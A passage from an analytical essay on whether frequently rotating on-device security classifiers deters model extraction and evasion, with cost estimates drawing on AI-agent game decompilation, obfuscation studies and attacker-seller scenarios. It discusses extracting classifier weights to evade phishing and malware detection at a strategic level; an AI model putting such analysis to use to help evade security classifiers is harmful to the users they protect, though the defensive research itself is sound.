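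TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the change to earlier volunteer work and automatic checking, as well as better models. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games, and AI mostly finished their work. Software can check whether the rebuilt code produces exactly the same program as the original, so an agent can keep trying for hours without a person grading its work.

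Both conditions also apply to a rotating classifier. An attacker who has extracted one version can reuse much of that work on the next, and can test a copied model automatically by comparing its scores with those of the original program. Extraction also takes less work than rebuilding a game, because the attacker needs only the parts of the program that prepare inputs and run the model.

The cost of a large project is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes how one developer rebuilt the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* in three months, with 83% of its functions matching the original exactly. The developer put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them. Subscription discounts explain only part of this gap. Tom's Hardware reports elsewhere that a $200 monthly subscription to OpenAI's coding tool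 buys $5,000 to $6,000 worth of use at standard prices. That discount would reduce $200,000 to about $7,000 or $8,000, which is still well above €1,200.

Obfuscation, which makes a program's code harder to read without changing what it does, may slow agents. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) predicts that agents will fail on many obfuscated commercial programs. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names and scrambled program flow still confused language models, though models trained to reason did better. These papers date from April and June, before the October reports. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) points out that an obfuscated program still gives the same outputs, so an agent can test its guesses by running it.

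### Automation on the vendor's side

Vendors can use the same agents. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), an automated system rewrote programs to make their weaknesses harder for AI models to find. Developing its rules took 433 hours and cost $731. Applying them to a program took 45 minutes and cost $1.94 on average. A vendor might be able to vary the code around a classifier just as cheaply, although the study did not test this.

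Automation doesn't help both sides equally, however. In the worked example, copying new weights already takes the attacker only an hour, so agents mainly save time on the first extraction and on repairs after a format change. If they make this work five times faster, roughly in line with the results of Doria and colleagues, the three-day repair takes 14 hours. The 12 monthly releases then delay the attacker by about seven days a year instead of 36.

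If agents also made the vendor's engineering work on new formats and features five times faster, each change would cost $1,160 instead of $5,800, so a day of protection would cost the same as before. But to get back to 36 days a year, the vendor would need 60 such releases instead of 12. The 48 extra releases would cost about $305,000, mostly for labels, testing and delivery. Agents could reduce the labelling and some of the testing, but they can't make users' devices install updates sooner or make a rare false alarm appear before someone runs the affected program.

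### Slow attackers and skilled sellers

The estimates so far assume a capable attacker who responds to every release. Many real attackers are probably less capable, like the phishers and spammers described earlier who used simple or outdated tricks. Rotation can stop these attackers even if it barely slows an expert.

For example, suppose 90% of attacks come from people who reuse old attacks and never adapt, and 10% from experts who re-attack almost immediately. With the same success rates as before, replacing the model cuts average attack success from 0.90 to 0.41. However, a single replacement is enough to achieve this, and weekly releases give no further protection against people who never adapt.

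Weekly releases help most against an attacker who adapts slowly. An attacker who needs ten days to respond to a new version has an average success rate of 0.72 against monthly releases but 0.35 against weekly ones, because each weekly version is replaced before the attacker has adapted to it.

A skilled seller could undo much of this benefit by selling slow attackers new attacks within hours of each release. If half of the non-adapting attackers in the example bought from a seller, average success would rise from 0.41 to 0.65. If all of them did, it would return to about 0.90. The seller could also recover the first-time cost from many customers, so even expensive changes of format might not deter extraction.

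But selling the tool brings new risks. The classifier's vendor can pose as a customer, buy the tool and train the next model on its output. Attacks made with the same tool may also resemble one another, as the altered pages did in the Chrome retraining test. The seller would then have to change the method as well as extract the new weights.

There is little evidence on whether such sellers exist for on-device classifiers. Sun and colleagues call attackers highly motivated, but they infer this from the money a competitor would save by stealing a model, not from observed thefts by phishers or malware authors. They found 60 cases in which several apps shared one model license, including a license that appeared in 12 apps. This suggests that some developers share licenses they should pay for, but it is not evidence that anyone sells ways to evade classifiers.

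The game projects are a closer parallel. The administrator of decomp.dev complained that people with AI subscriptions were copying unfinished human-led projects and racing to release their own versions. Once skilled people had published the groundwork, less skilled ones could use it. Others could likewise have reused the Cylance bypass without extracting the model.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defenses for AI on phones, that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how apps use their models. The worked example may therefore underestimate what attackers spend to attack some products. Better evidence would include the prices of evasion tools, how soon they work again after an update, and how many people buy them. A vendor could collect some of this by monitoring criminal forums and testing the tools sold there against each new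 release.
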